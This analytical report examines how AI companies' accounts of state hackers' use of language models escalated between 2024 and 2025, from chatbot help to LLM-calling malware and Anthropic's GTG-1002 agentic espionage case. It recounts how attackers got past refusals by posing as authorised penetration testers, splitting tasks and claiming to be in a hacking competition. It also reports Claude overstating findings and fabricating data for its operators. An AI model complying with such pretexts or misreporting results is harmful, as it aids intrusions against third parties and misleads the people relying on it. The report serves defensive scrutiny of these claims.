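# How AI companies' claims about state hackers' use of AI escalated from 2024 to 2025

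## February 2024 to January 2025: reports of faster work but no new capabilities

Large language models are programs that answer written requests with text or computer code. Hackers who work for governments were trying them by 2023. Most public knowledge of this comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse of their own models that they found and stopped. One of the earliest was OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February 2024 alongside a longer post by Microsoft, a backer of OpenAI. The two companies had caught five groups and concluded that the models had been of little help to them. By November 2025, AI companies were making much larger claims. Google (2025) reported malicious software that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, and the AI company Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign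 that its model Claude had largely carried out. The early reports are the baseline for judging that change, but they rest on less measurement than their wording suggests.

### What a provider can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers has its users' account details, their prompts and the model's answers. It can compare these with outside information, such as internet addresses that a hacking group has used before. It usually cannot see the network under attack, so it does not know whether a script that its model helped to write ever ran, or whether anyone fell for a phishing email (a message meant to trick the reader into opening a harmful file or giving up a password). It also cannot see what the same people type into a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the company's investigators as seeing the middle of an operation, after the attackers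 have obtained email addresses and internet access but before they release finished malware.

Uplift, novel capability and autonomy are easily confused when describing AI-assisted hacking. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A novel capability is something the attacker could not do before, and autonomy is the share of the operation that the AI carries out without a person directing each step. Suppose a group writes twenty phishing emails a day in English. If a chatbot drafts them on request and the group now sends two hundred a day, the uplift is large, but the group is doing familiar work and a person still requests every email. If the chatbot lets the group write convincing Korean, which none of its members speak, that is a novel capability even at five emails a day. If an AI agent picks the targets and sends the original twenty English emails a day by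 itself, autonomy is high, but the number of victims may not change.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, make similar distinctions in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They separate "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster or more numerous, and they treat autonomous systems as a further risk. They also explain that researchers measure uplift by giving people a task and assessing how much better they do it with the model's help. A provider's logs cover only what hackers did with the model, so they lack the other half of that comparison.

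### The posts of 14 February 2024

The five groups were state actors, meaning hackers whom investigators link to a government. The names and most of the details come from Microsoft.

| Group | Link to a government, as Microsoft stated it | Uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese, state-affiliated | Research on companies and security tools; debugging and scripts; text probably meant for phishing; commands of the kind intruders use after a break-in |
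| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese, state-affiliated | Translation of technical papers; public information on intelligence agencies; coding errors; ways to hide a running program |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iranian, with an assessed connection to the Revolutionary Guard Corps | Phishing emails, one of them posing as a development agency; app and web code; ways to evade detection and disable antivirus software |
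| Emerald Sleet | North Korean | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; text probably meant for phishing; publicly known software flaws; basic scripts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence (GRU Unit 26165) | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |

Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups at the time, 160 of which it classed as nation-state actors. Its analysts collected activity from servers and other infrastructure that they already knew these groups used, then passed it to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its platform and closed the accounts. The companies could therefore identify the users from Microsoft's long tracking of the groups and did not have to guess from prompts. The users' identity is probably the most reliable part of the two posts, although neither company published the technical traces that tied the accounts to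 the groups. Because the search started from known infrastructure, it also had a good chance of missing groups that used new servers.

Much of the activity was mundane. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Reuters in an interview published in Arab News' *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024). Neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would say how many accounts were involved or how active they were, so outsiders could not tell how much each group had used the technology.

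Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had "not yet observed particularly novel or unique" techniques and had identified no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. It recorded one refusal, when Salmon Typhoon asked a model for code with potential malicious intent.

### Where "limited, incremental" came from

Journalists and later reports picked up a phrase from OpenAI's February post, which said under its headline that the company's findings showed its models offer "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking tasks. Further down, OpenAI attributed the phrase to earlier red-team assessments, in which outside experts had tried to misuse GPT-4, then its leading model, and had compared it with publicly available tools that do not use AI. OpenAI described the five groups' activity as "consistent with" those assessments, but a reader who saw only the statement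 under the headline would take it as the result of investigating the groups.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, reports testing that fits this description. OpenAI had hired cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4 on finding and exploiting software flaws and on social engineering, or manipulating people. The model could explain some flaws if the code was short enough for it to process at once, but it performed poorly at building exploits, the code used to attack those flaws. In social engineering, it performed poorly at listing targets and applying recent information, but it drafted realistic messages when an expert supplied the right background on the target. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network, though it might speed up chores such as reading through logs.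 The card's cybersecurity section gives no scores and does not use the words "limited, incremental", which come from a later summary.

The phrase is a fair summary of how GPT-4 compared with other hacking tools, but it is weak as a finding about the five groups. Three of them wanted help with phishing text, one of the few tasks where the testers had found GPT-4 effective. "Consistent with" is also a weak claim, because nobody had measured what the groups gained, and requests for translation and debugging would look the same in the logs whether the model saved a hacker ten minutes a week or half of every working day.

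### OpenAI's report of October 2024

Eight months later, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, many of them propaganda campaigns. Three of the report's case studies were about hacking, and OpenAI began investigating all three after tips from outside the company.

In May 2024, SweetSpecter, which OpenAI called a suspected China-based adversary, sent OpenAI employees emails with a malicious attachment. The company's security systems blocked them. OpenAI's investigators traced the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. The users had asked what attachment names would get past filters, how to exploit the infrastructure of a large car manufacturer, and how to find systems still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in a widely used software component.

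CyberAv3ngers had a firmer public link to a government, since earlier reporting had tied the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was known for attacking the small industrial computers that run water systems, including an attack on a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Its members asked ChatGPT for default passwords for such devices and for lists of industrial routers common in Jordan. They also asked how to copy the file where Windows stores password data, a question that makes most sense from someone who already has access to the computer.

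In the third case, prompts to ChatGPT allowed OpenAI to describe spyware that was not yet fully operational. STORM-0817, an Iran-based group, was still building Android spyware that could collect contacts, call logs, screenshots and location. It used ChatGPT to debug the code and to develop the server software that would receive the stolen data. OpenAI published the test server's domain name and file paths as indicators of compromise, technical traces that let others look for the same intrusion. The February posts had included no such indicators for the ChatGPT accounts.

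OpenAI wrote that its models "did not appear" to have given SweetSpecter anything the group could not have found in public resources. For CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817, it reused the phrase "limited, incremental capabilities", now introduced by "we believe". The phrase had earlier described a result from tests of GPT-4, but here it expressed an opinion about particular hackers. OpenAI's standard, whether the same help was available elsewhere, is a sensible test of novel capability, because anyone can look up a default password. But it does not show how much uplift the models gave, since without ChatGPT, STORM-0817 might have finished its spyware on the same day, finished it a month later, or given up.

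### Google's study of Gemini

Google published the broadest of the early reports, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, on 29 January 2025. The company's threat intelligence group started with hacking groups it already tracked, found their activity on the web version of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and examined their prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the research ran over the course of 2024.

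Google identified government-backed groups from more than 20 countries that used Gemini. More than 20 of the groups were backed by China, more than 10 by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. Iranian hackers were the heaviest users, even though China had more groups. One group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of Iranian use, which included phishing material, research on defence experts and lists of known software flaws. The Chinese groups' prompts resembled those of an IT administrator, such as a request for help installing an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network. North Koreans used Gemini to draft cover letters, which Google linked to the country's scheme to place workers in Western companies under false identities.

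Google concluded that hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". It compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two ready-made toolkits for security testing that attackers also use, and added that less skilled hackers could now build tools and adopt existing techniques more quickly. Google gave no figure for this uplift.

The reassurance rested partly on Gemini's safety filters, which Google said had blocked the more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers can get much useful code without triggering a filter because the code is not itself malicious. In one of Google's own cases, for example, Gemini gave a North Korean group short pieces of code that check whether a program is running in a virtual machine. Malware uses this check to hide from analysts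 who study it in virtual machines.

An outside test from the same winter reached a similar conclusion. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot and ran them on three leading models. The models answered between 90% and 99% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 55%, GPT-4 on 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 33%. The models complied in 64% to 81% of cases even when the request stated a malicious purpose, so refusals were not what held attackers back. The two researchers, both at Cisco, still rated the danger as moderate, because this kind of help speeds up known techniques but does not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. Their evidence is a useful check on Google's and OpenAI's claims because it does not come from a provider's logs, but they graded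 the answers and did not watch anyone use them.

Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. Their study drew on more than 12,000 misuse attempts catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, so that part of it provides little independent confirmation of the group's findings. Its new evidence was a test in which an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest.

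### What the reports could have missed

All of these investigations began with hackers someone already knew about. Microsoft and Google started with groups they were already tracking, and OpenAI's three cases of October 2024 started with tips. A group that opened accounts through addresses with no known link to hacking and asked innocent-looking questions would probably not appear in any of the reports. Skilled groups are more likely to take such precautions, so the reports may over-represent less skilled users and miss the groups best able to use a model in new ways.

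Hackers could also choose among different AI models. Google saw members of APT43, a North Korean group, visiting several publicly available AI tools outside Google but could not determine what they did there. Closing an account may only move the activity elsewhere. After OpenAI banned a propaganda network it called A2Z, some of the network's social media accounts stopped posting for a few months and then resumed. A few of the new posts appeared to be AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models.

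AI use is hardest to detect when attackers run a model on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal parameters, and the developer then receives none of the user's prompts. Google saw little Russian activity on Gemini, and most of it looked harmless. It offered locally run models as one possible reason for the low use. Russian hackers might also have used Russian products to avoid monitoring, or preferred another Western company's model. Google did not know which explanation was right, so its low figure for Russia does not show how much Russian state hackers used AI overall.

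Security companies that study attacks from the victims' side could fill some of this gap. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told TechTarget that his company's findings closely matched Google's and that it still saw no sophisticated or previously unseen malware made with AI. Delamotte also found the report consistent with what she had observed. Their agreement counts for more than another model provider's would, because they had some chance of noticing a new kind of attack whichever model had produced it, though much less chance of noticing that a model had helped someone finish ordinary malware sooner.

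## August to early November 2025: malware that calls a language model

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had done far more with AI than ask for scripts. This person used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands as well as write them, in an extortion campaign that may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The report also described government-linked hackers, but most of what they did with Claude was closer to what OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had already seen.

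### Anthropic's criminal and state cases

The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points and collected passwords inside the networks it entered. It disguised a hacking tool to get past Windows' built-in antivirus software, and tried other disguises when the first ones failed. It read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

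Anthropic wrote that Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take, although the criminal had set out preferred methods in the instruction file. The reports of 2024 had hardly mentioned this kind of autonomy. Anthropic did not estimate how much of the work Claude did without direction. It could probably see more of this operation than a provider sees when hackers only use a chatbot, because an agent has to read the results of the commands it runs on a victim's network, and those results pass through the provider's systems. Outsiders still had to trust Anthropic's account, because Anthropic named no victims and the prompts and ransom notes in the report were simulated examples.

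Anthropic did not link the extortionist, or two malware makers in the same report, to any government. The malware makers were a ransomware seller based in Britain and a Russian-speaking developer. The developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files to check them against many virus scanners, within two hours of Claude generating the code. This is a rare case of a provider tracing its model's output outside its own logs.

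The most serious state case was a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets by a hacker or group that Anthropic called Chinese. The attackers appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. They used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US research organisation MITRE. This count shows how widely they used Claude, but it is weak evidence of how much Claude helped them or acted on its own, since one question about each tactic would produce the same count. Anthropic described Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst, so people were apparently still running the campaign. Anthropic based its attribution on the attackers' methods, their use of Chinese and targets that suited Chinese interests. It named no known group and gave no level of confidence.

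Workers in North Korea's false-identity job scheme, which earns money for the state, were using Claude to get remote jobs and keep them. About 80% of their use looked like work for a current employer. Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that North Korea therefore no longer needed to spend years training them. If so, Claude gave them a novel capability, though for fraud rather than hacking. But Anthropic inferred their lack of skill from what they asked, and people often ask a chatbot for help with things they could do themselves.

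A different North Korean group, known for spreading malware through fake job interviews, got no help from Claude. Anthropic automatically banned two of the group's four new accounts in October 2024, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

### OpenAI's report of October 2025

OpenAI's conclusion two months later was much calmer. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that OpenAI's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Most of the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing methods.

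The report covered three hacking operations. OpenAI linked one to Russian-speaking criminals, who used ChatGPT to build pieces of password-stealing malware. The second involved Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. The overlap was consistent with North Korean hacking, but OpenAI said it could not independently determine who was responsible. It also found no evidence that its models had generated the malware used in that campaign.

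The third case had a firmer link to a state. Chinese-language users overlapped with a group that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint already tracked, and at least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI judged its members technically competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic but used a single fixed key. They also looked into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

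The two companies' findings are compatible. Anthropic's most striking case involved a criminal whose agent acted inside victims' networks, whereas the hackers in OpenAI's report obtained text and code from its models to use elsewhere. OpenAI also still judged its models by whether they offered anything that public sources did not. By that standard, much of what Claude did for the attackers in Vietnam might have counted as "incremental efficiency", the phrase OpenAI used for its Chinese-language case.

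### Google's "new operational phase"

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that attackers had moved beyond the productivity gains Google had reported in January and were now "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

Google listed five malware families, or groups of closely related malicious programs. The functions and statuses below are as Google reported them. Google did not say who made PROMPTLOCK, but NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies it as a research prototype from New York University.

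| Family | Function | Use of a language model | Status | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Calls none; contains prompts meant to mislead AI security tools | Observed in operations | None; publicly available tool |
| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program and tries to spread | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental | None; file names suggest criminals |
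| PROMPTLOCK | Ransomware: steals and encrypts files | Has a model write scripts as it runs | Experimental | University researchers |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | Asks a Qwen model for Windows commands | Observed in operations | APT28, Russian state |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' login credentials | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations | None |

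Only PROMPTSTEAL was linked to a state. Three malware families had been used in operations, but one of them, FRUITSHELL, does not call a language model. That leaves PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT as evidence that attackers were using malware that calls a model while it runs. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* matches QUIETVAULT to the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, in which someone published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool.

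Google used milder language elsewhere on the same day. In its short public summary, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025), Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. Both descriptions fit the five families better than the main report's opening does.

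### PROMPTSTEAL, the one state case

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had described this malware in July, calling it LAMEHUG. According to *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the team learned on 10 July that emails supposedly from a ministry official were circulating among government bodies. The attackers had sent them from a hijacked account and attached an archive containing the malware. Other versions of the malware were disguised as an AI image generator.

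Once someone opens the program, it sends a written request to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The request goes to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returns Windows commands, which the malware runs without checking. One request produces commands that record details of the computer and its network. Another produces commands that search the user's folders for office documents, PDFs and text files and copy them to one place. The malware then sends everything to a server the attackers control. Google thought the attackers had probably used stolen access keys to reach Hugging Face.

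CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28 with "a moderate level of confidence". APT28 is the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, one of the five in the February 2024 posts. Google named the same group without qualification and dated its own identification to June, but did not explain how it identified the group. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same malware and also names APT28, but MITRE compiles its entries from published reports, so this adds little independent support. Neither CERT-UA nor Google said how many computers the malware had infected or what it had stolen.

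The case still improved on the evidence of 2024 because the finding did not depend on an AI company's private logs. Ukrainian investigators had the malware itself and could see which model it called and what it was built to steal. The case also showed a Russian group using a model outside the big American companies' services, one of the possibilities Google had raised in January to explain why it saw so little Russian activity on Gemini. Billy Leonard, a technical lead at Google Threat Intelligence Group, raised a related worry in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) that although Google can add safeguards to Gemini, hackers who download an open model may be able to weaken its safeguards.

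### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK

Google found the PROMPTFLUX malware by searching VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. Its author kept uploading new versions, probably to see which scanners would catch them. The author intended Gemini to rewrite the malware regularly (every hour in one version) so that antivirus programs that look for known code would not recognise it. But the author had switched off this function in the version that Google described most fully. Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

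Tony Gee of the consultancy 3B Data Security called Google's discoveries "pretty minor" in an interview for O'Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025). Citing the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, Gee argued that PROMPTFLUX relied on Gemini for ways to evade antivirus software, which Gemini could not provide. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental but was "a step forward from hypothetical", and that he expected it to become practical soon. His argument is a reasonable defence of reporting PROMPTFLUX, but it concerns what attackers may do later, whereas Google had announced a phase that was already operational.

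The security company ESET had found samples of PROMPTLOCK on VirusTotal in August and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. In an update on 3 September, ESET (2025) reported that the samples closely resembled a university prototype and were probably a proof of concept. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing the prototype, showed that open models could generate working ransomware components and carry an attack through from exploring a computer to writing a personalised demand. This demonstrates what the technique can do but is not evidence that hackers had used it, although Google included the work in a section on "threat actors" developing new AI capabilities.

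### What the attackers gained by calling a model

Malware that queries a language model could, in principle, adapt to what it finds on each computer. PROMPTSTEAL barely did so, because it sent the same prewritten requests each time. The model's answers were ordinary too. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting the malware, lists standard Windows utilities for showing system details and running programs among the commands PROMPTSTEAL used. APT28 could have put such commands directly into the malware.

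In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the security company Wiz argued that the attackers behind several attacks, including LAMEHUG and s1ngularity, could have generated the code beforehand, tested it and packed it into the malware. Calling a model instead made the attacks less reliable, and some failed, partly because the models refused. It also left records with the AI services, which could have cut the malware off. The author suspected that the attackers had used AI mainly for its novelty.

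One plausible advantage was that code a model writes afresh on each computer may get past scanners that look for known patterns. But the malware has to carry its prompts and usually an access key, which investigators can search for. In a talk published as SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, two researchers described searching a year of VirusTotal uploads and finding more than 7,000 files with embedded keys for AI services. By also searching for built-in prompts, they found malware that nobody had identified before.

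PROMPTSTEAL is therefore good evidence that a state actor had tried a new technique, but not that the technique let it do anything new or helped it much. Russian hackers could steal documents long before language models existed. Recorded Future put the malware on the third of five levels in its own AI maturity scale and found that AI was still mostly strengthening familiar methods. Security companies have some interest in that conclusion because they sell defences against familiar methods, but the malware's fixed requests and ordinary commands support it.

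A later study suggests that malware involving AI had rarely reached victims before PROMPTSTEAL appeared. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples with some connection to AI, including ordinary malware that only used an AI brand as bait. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and the company's products detected all of them. None belonged to Google's five families. But the data from those computers ended in June 2025, so it cannot show whether such malware spread in the months before Google's announcement.

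### State hackers on Gemini

Google's evidence on how state hackers used Gemini had changed much less than its headline. Google repeatedly described their activity as similar to what it had found in January. APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, wanted help with code for controlling infected computers. A suspected Chinese hacker got around a refusal by claiming to be in a hacking competition, then kept using that excuse.

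Two Iranian cases fit that description less well. APT42 tried to build a tool that would turn plain-language questions into searches of stolen or otherwise sensitive personal data, for example to find a phone number's owner or follow someone's travel. Google did not say whether it worked. Another group, TEMP.Zagros, had moved from public hacking tools to its own malware and used Gemini to help with the research. Google called this "an evolution in the group's capability", which sounds like more than a gain in speed, but Google did not show that the group needed Gemini to do this. The group also gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

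In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covered the last quarter of 2025, again described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

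## November 2025: Anthropic's report of a largely autonomous espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, eight days after Google announced its "new operational phase", Anthropic reported a spying operation in which Claude had done most of the hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of an AI carrying out most of a large-scale cyberattack by itself. It wrote that people had still been directing the work in the extortion campaign it had described in August.

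### What Anthropic found

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies AI models' dangerous capabilities, gave more detail under oath on 17 December, at a hearing that the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said that automated checks had caught the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity and prompted staff to investigate. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

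The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but did not name the victims or explain how it had confirmed them. The missing explanation matters because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so its own record of an attack does not prove that the attack worked. VentureBeat put the number of breaches at four, but that figure may be unreliable because the same article quotes the phrase "10-15 skilled operators" from Anthropic's report, where it does not appear.

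To get Claude's help, the attackers posed as security professionals doing authorised tests and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

### Who decided what

The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework gave tasks to several copies of Claude, which ran ordinary security-testing tools. The framework then used the results to set the next tasks. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per "hacking campaign", which seems to mean the attack on a single target.

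| Phase | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Chose the targets | Very little |
| Exploring | Reviewed the results and decided whether to attack | Mapped several targets' systems at once and looked for weak points |
| Breaking in | Approved the use of an exploit | Wrote and tested the exploit, then used it after approval |
| Moving through the network | Reviewed stolen login details and approved access to especially sensitive systems | Collected and tested login details and worked out what each one opened |
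| Collecting data | Approved what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value |
| Keeping records | Used the records to plan further work | Wrote up every stage of the attack |

According to Anthropic, Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. At one technology company, it searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and judged how valuable each item would be to a spy. A person reviewed the results only before approving what to take. Anthropic also saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

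Because Claude worked from what it had just found, it had far more autonomy than the models used in the 2024 cases or by PROMPTSTEAL, whose requests were fixed. But people could stop each attack at several points. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Claude did not test a target's systems until a person had reviewed its list of them (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Klein said this was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic.

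### "80 to 90 percent"

Anthropic's best-known claim was that Claude had done "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". As evidence, the company cited the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also pointed out that Claude took in much more data than it wrote, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic did not publish a list of tasks showing who did each one.

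Anthropic's shorter post originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which matches the full report. Making 5,000 requests would take about a second at the speed first stated, but about 42 minutes at two requests per second.

Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person to have typed every instruction, but it does not show that Claude made the decisions, because ordinary software can send requests just as fast. According to Anthropic, the attackers' framework kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, so some of the apparent autonomy may have come from rules that people had written beforehand. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over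 claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Her argument is convincing for scanning networks and testing passwords, which hackers automated long ago, but less so for writing an exploit to suit a particular flaw or judging the value of stolen documents, since a fixed script would struggle with both.

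Anthropic's report also includes two examples with timings, from which one can work out how much of the time people spent on each task.

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8%–14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4%–14% |

In the first example, the operator's share is lowest, at 0.8%, when the shortest human review is paired with Claude's longest run (2 minutes out of 242). It is highest, at 14%, when the longest review is paired with the shortest run (10 minutes out of 70). If longer runs also needed longer reviews, the operator's share in both examples would be about 3% to 5%.

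Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%, mostly above Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic probably counted something other than hours, or included tasks that needed more human attention, but it did not explain the calculation. The timings support the general claim that Claude worked for long periods between human decisions, but they are only two examples, and Anthropic chose them.

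The meaning of the figure also changed as Anthropic repeated it. In the full report, it was a share of "tactical work", which leaves out choosing targets and deciding when to attack. In the shorter post, it was a share of "the campaign". At the hearing, Graham told Congress that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work "that previously required humans to do". That is a claim about how much labour the attackers saved, which cannot be inferred from request speeds.

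Members of Congress went further. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the attack showed that complex campaigns could now run "with little to no human interaction". Another member, Seth Magaziner, called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", although Graham described the targets in written testimony as foreign governments and global companies.

### What the percentage leaves out

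The timings start when an operator enters a target, so they leave out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was "the hardest part of this entire system" and that people had done it. They had to set up servers, write the software that gave Claude its tasks, and connect Claude to the hacking tools. Anthropic did not estimate how long this took. If building the framework took 300 hours, for example, that would add ten hours of human work for each of the 30 targets, far more than the few minutes of review in either of Anthropic's examples. The hours per target would fall if the group reused the framework, which is one reason to worry about such systems even if the first one takes a lot of work to build.

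A high percentage also does not show how much the attackers gained from Claude. Suppose an operator using existing tools could have found and exploited the flaw in the first example with half an hour of attention. Claude would then have saved less than half an hour. If a specialist would have needed two days, Claude would have saved almost all of that time. Claude's share of the work is the same in both cases, but the uplift is much greater in the second. Graham defined uplift correctly in his testimony but then offered the 80 to 90 percent figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, as an example of it.

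Klein did make the right kind of comparison, telling CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham gave Congress the same number as a "preliminary estimate". Neither explained how Anthropic had arrived at it, or whether the team was assumed to have the automated tools that hackers already have. The day after the report came out, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had really sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

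Claude's mistakes made it less useful to the hackers, by an unknown amount. Anthropic disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham said operators therefore had to spend more time checking its results. It is unclear whether the review times in Anthropic's examples include this checking. If they do not, people did more of the work than those times suggest. The disclosure is some of the more believable evidence in the report, because it weakens the company's main claim.

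### The link to China

Anthropic attributed the campaign more firmly in its full report than in its shorter post. In the report, it called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification, while in the post it said it had reached this judgement "with high confidence". MITRE was more cautious, describing the group in its catalogue entry as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star, pointed out that the report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said they also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared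 to stop during a Chinese holiday. Graham later added that they took lunch breaks, and that technical evidence came from the network the group had used to hide its connections to Claude. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence it could not reveal.

The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these reasons, since investigators can compare servers and addresses with those from earlier attacks. But Anthropic published no details of the overlap and did not name any known group that GTG-1002 resembled. The working hours are weaker evidence. They suggest people with office jobs in or near China's time zone, but a private contractor's staff could keep the same hours as government employees, and a careful group could fake them. The targets would interest a Chinese intelligence service, but many other spies are also interested in technology companies and government agencies. Together,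 the reasons make a Chinese state link plausible. Whether they justify "high confidence" depends mainly on evidence Anthropic kept private.

China rejected the accusation. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was unfamiliar with the specifics but dismissed "groundless accusations" made without evidence. He added that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. This general denial did not address any of Anthropic's reasons for the accusation, most of which were not yet public.

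### Critics and replies

Some critics dismissed the report as marketing, but others had more specific objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack, made a similar complaint. Anthropic had not named the tools the attackers used or explained how a security team might recognise an AI agent in its network, and outsiders could verify very little.

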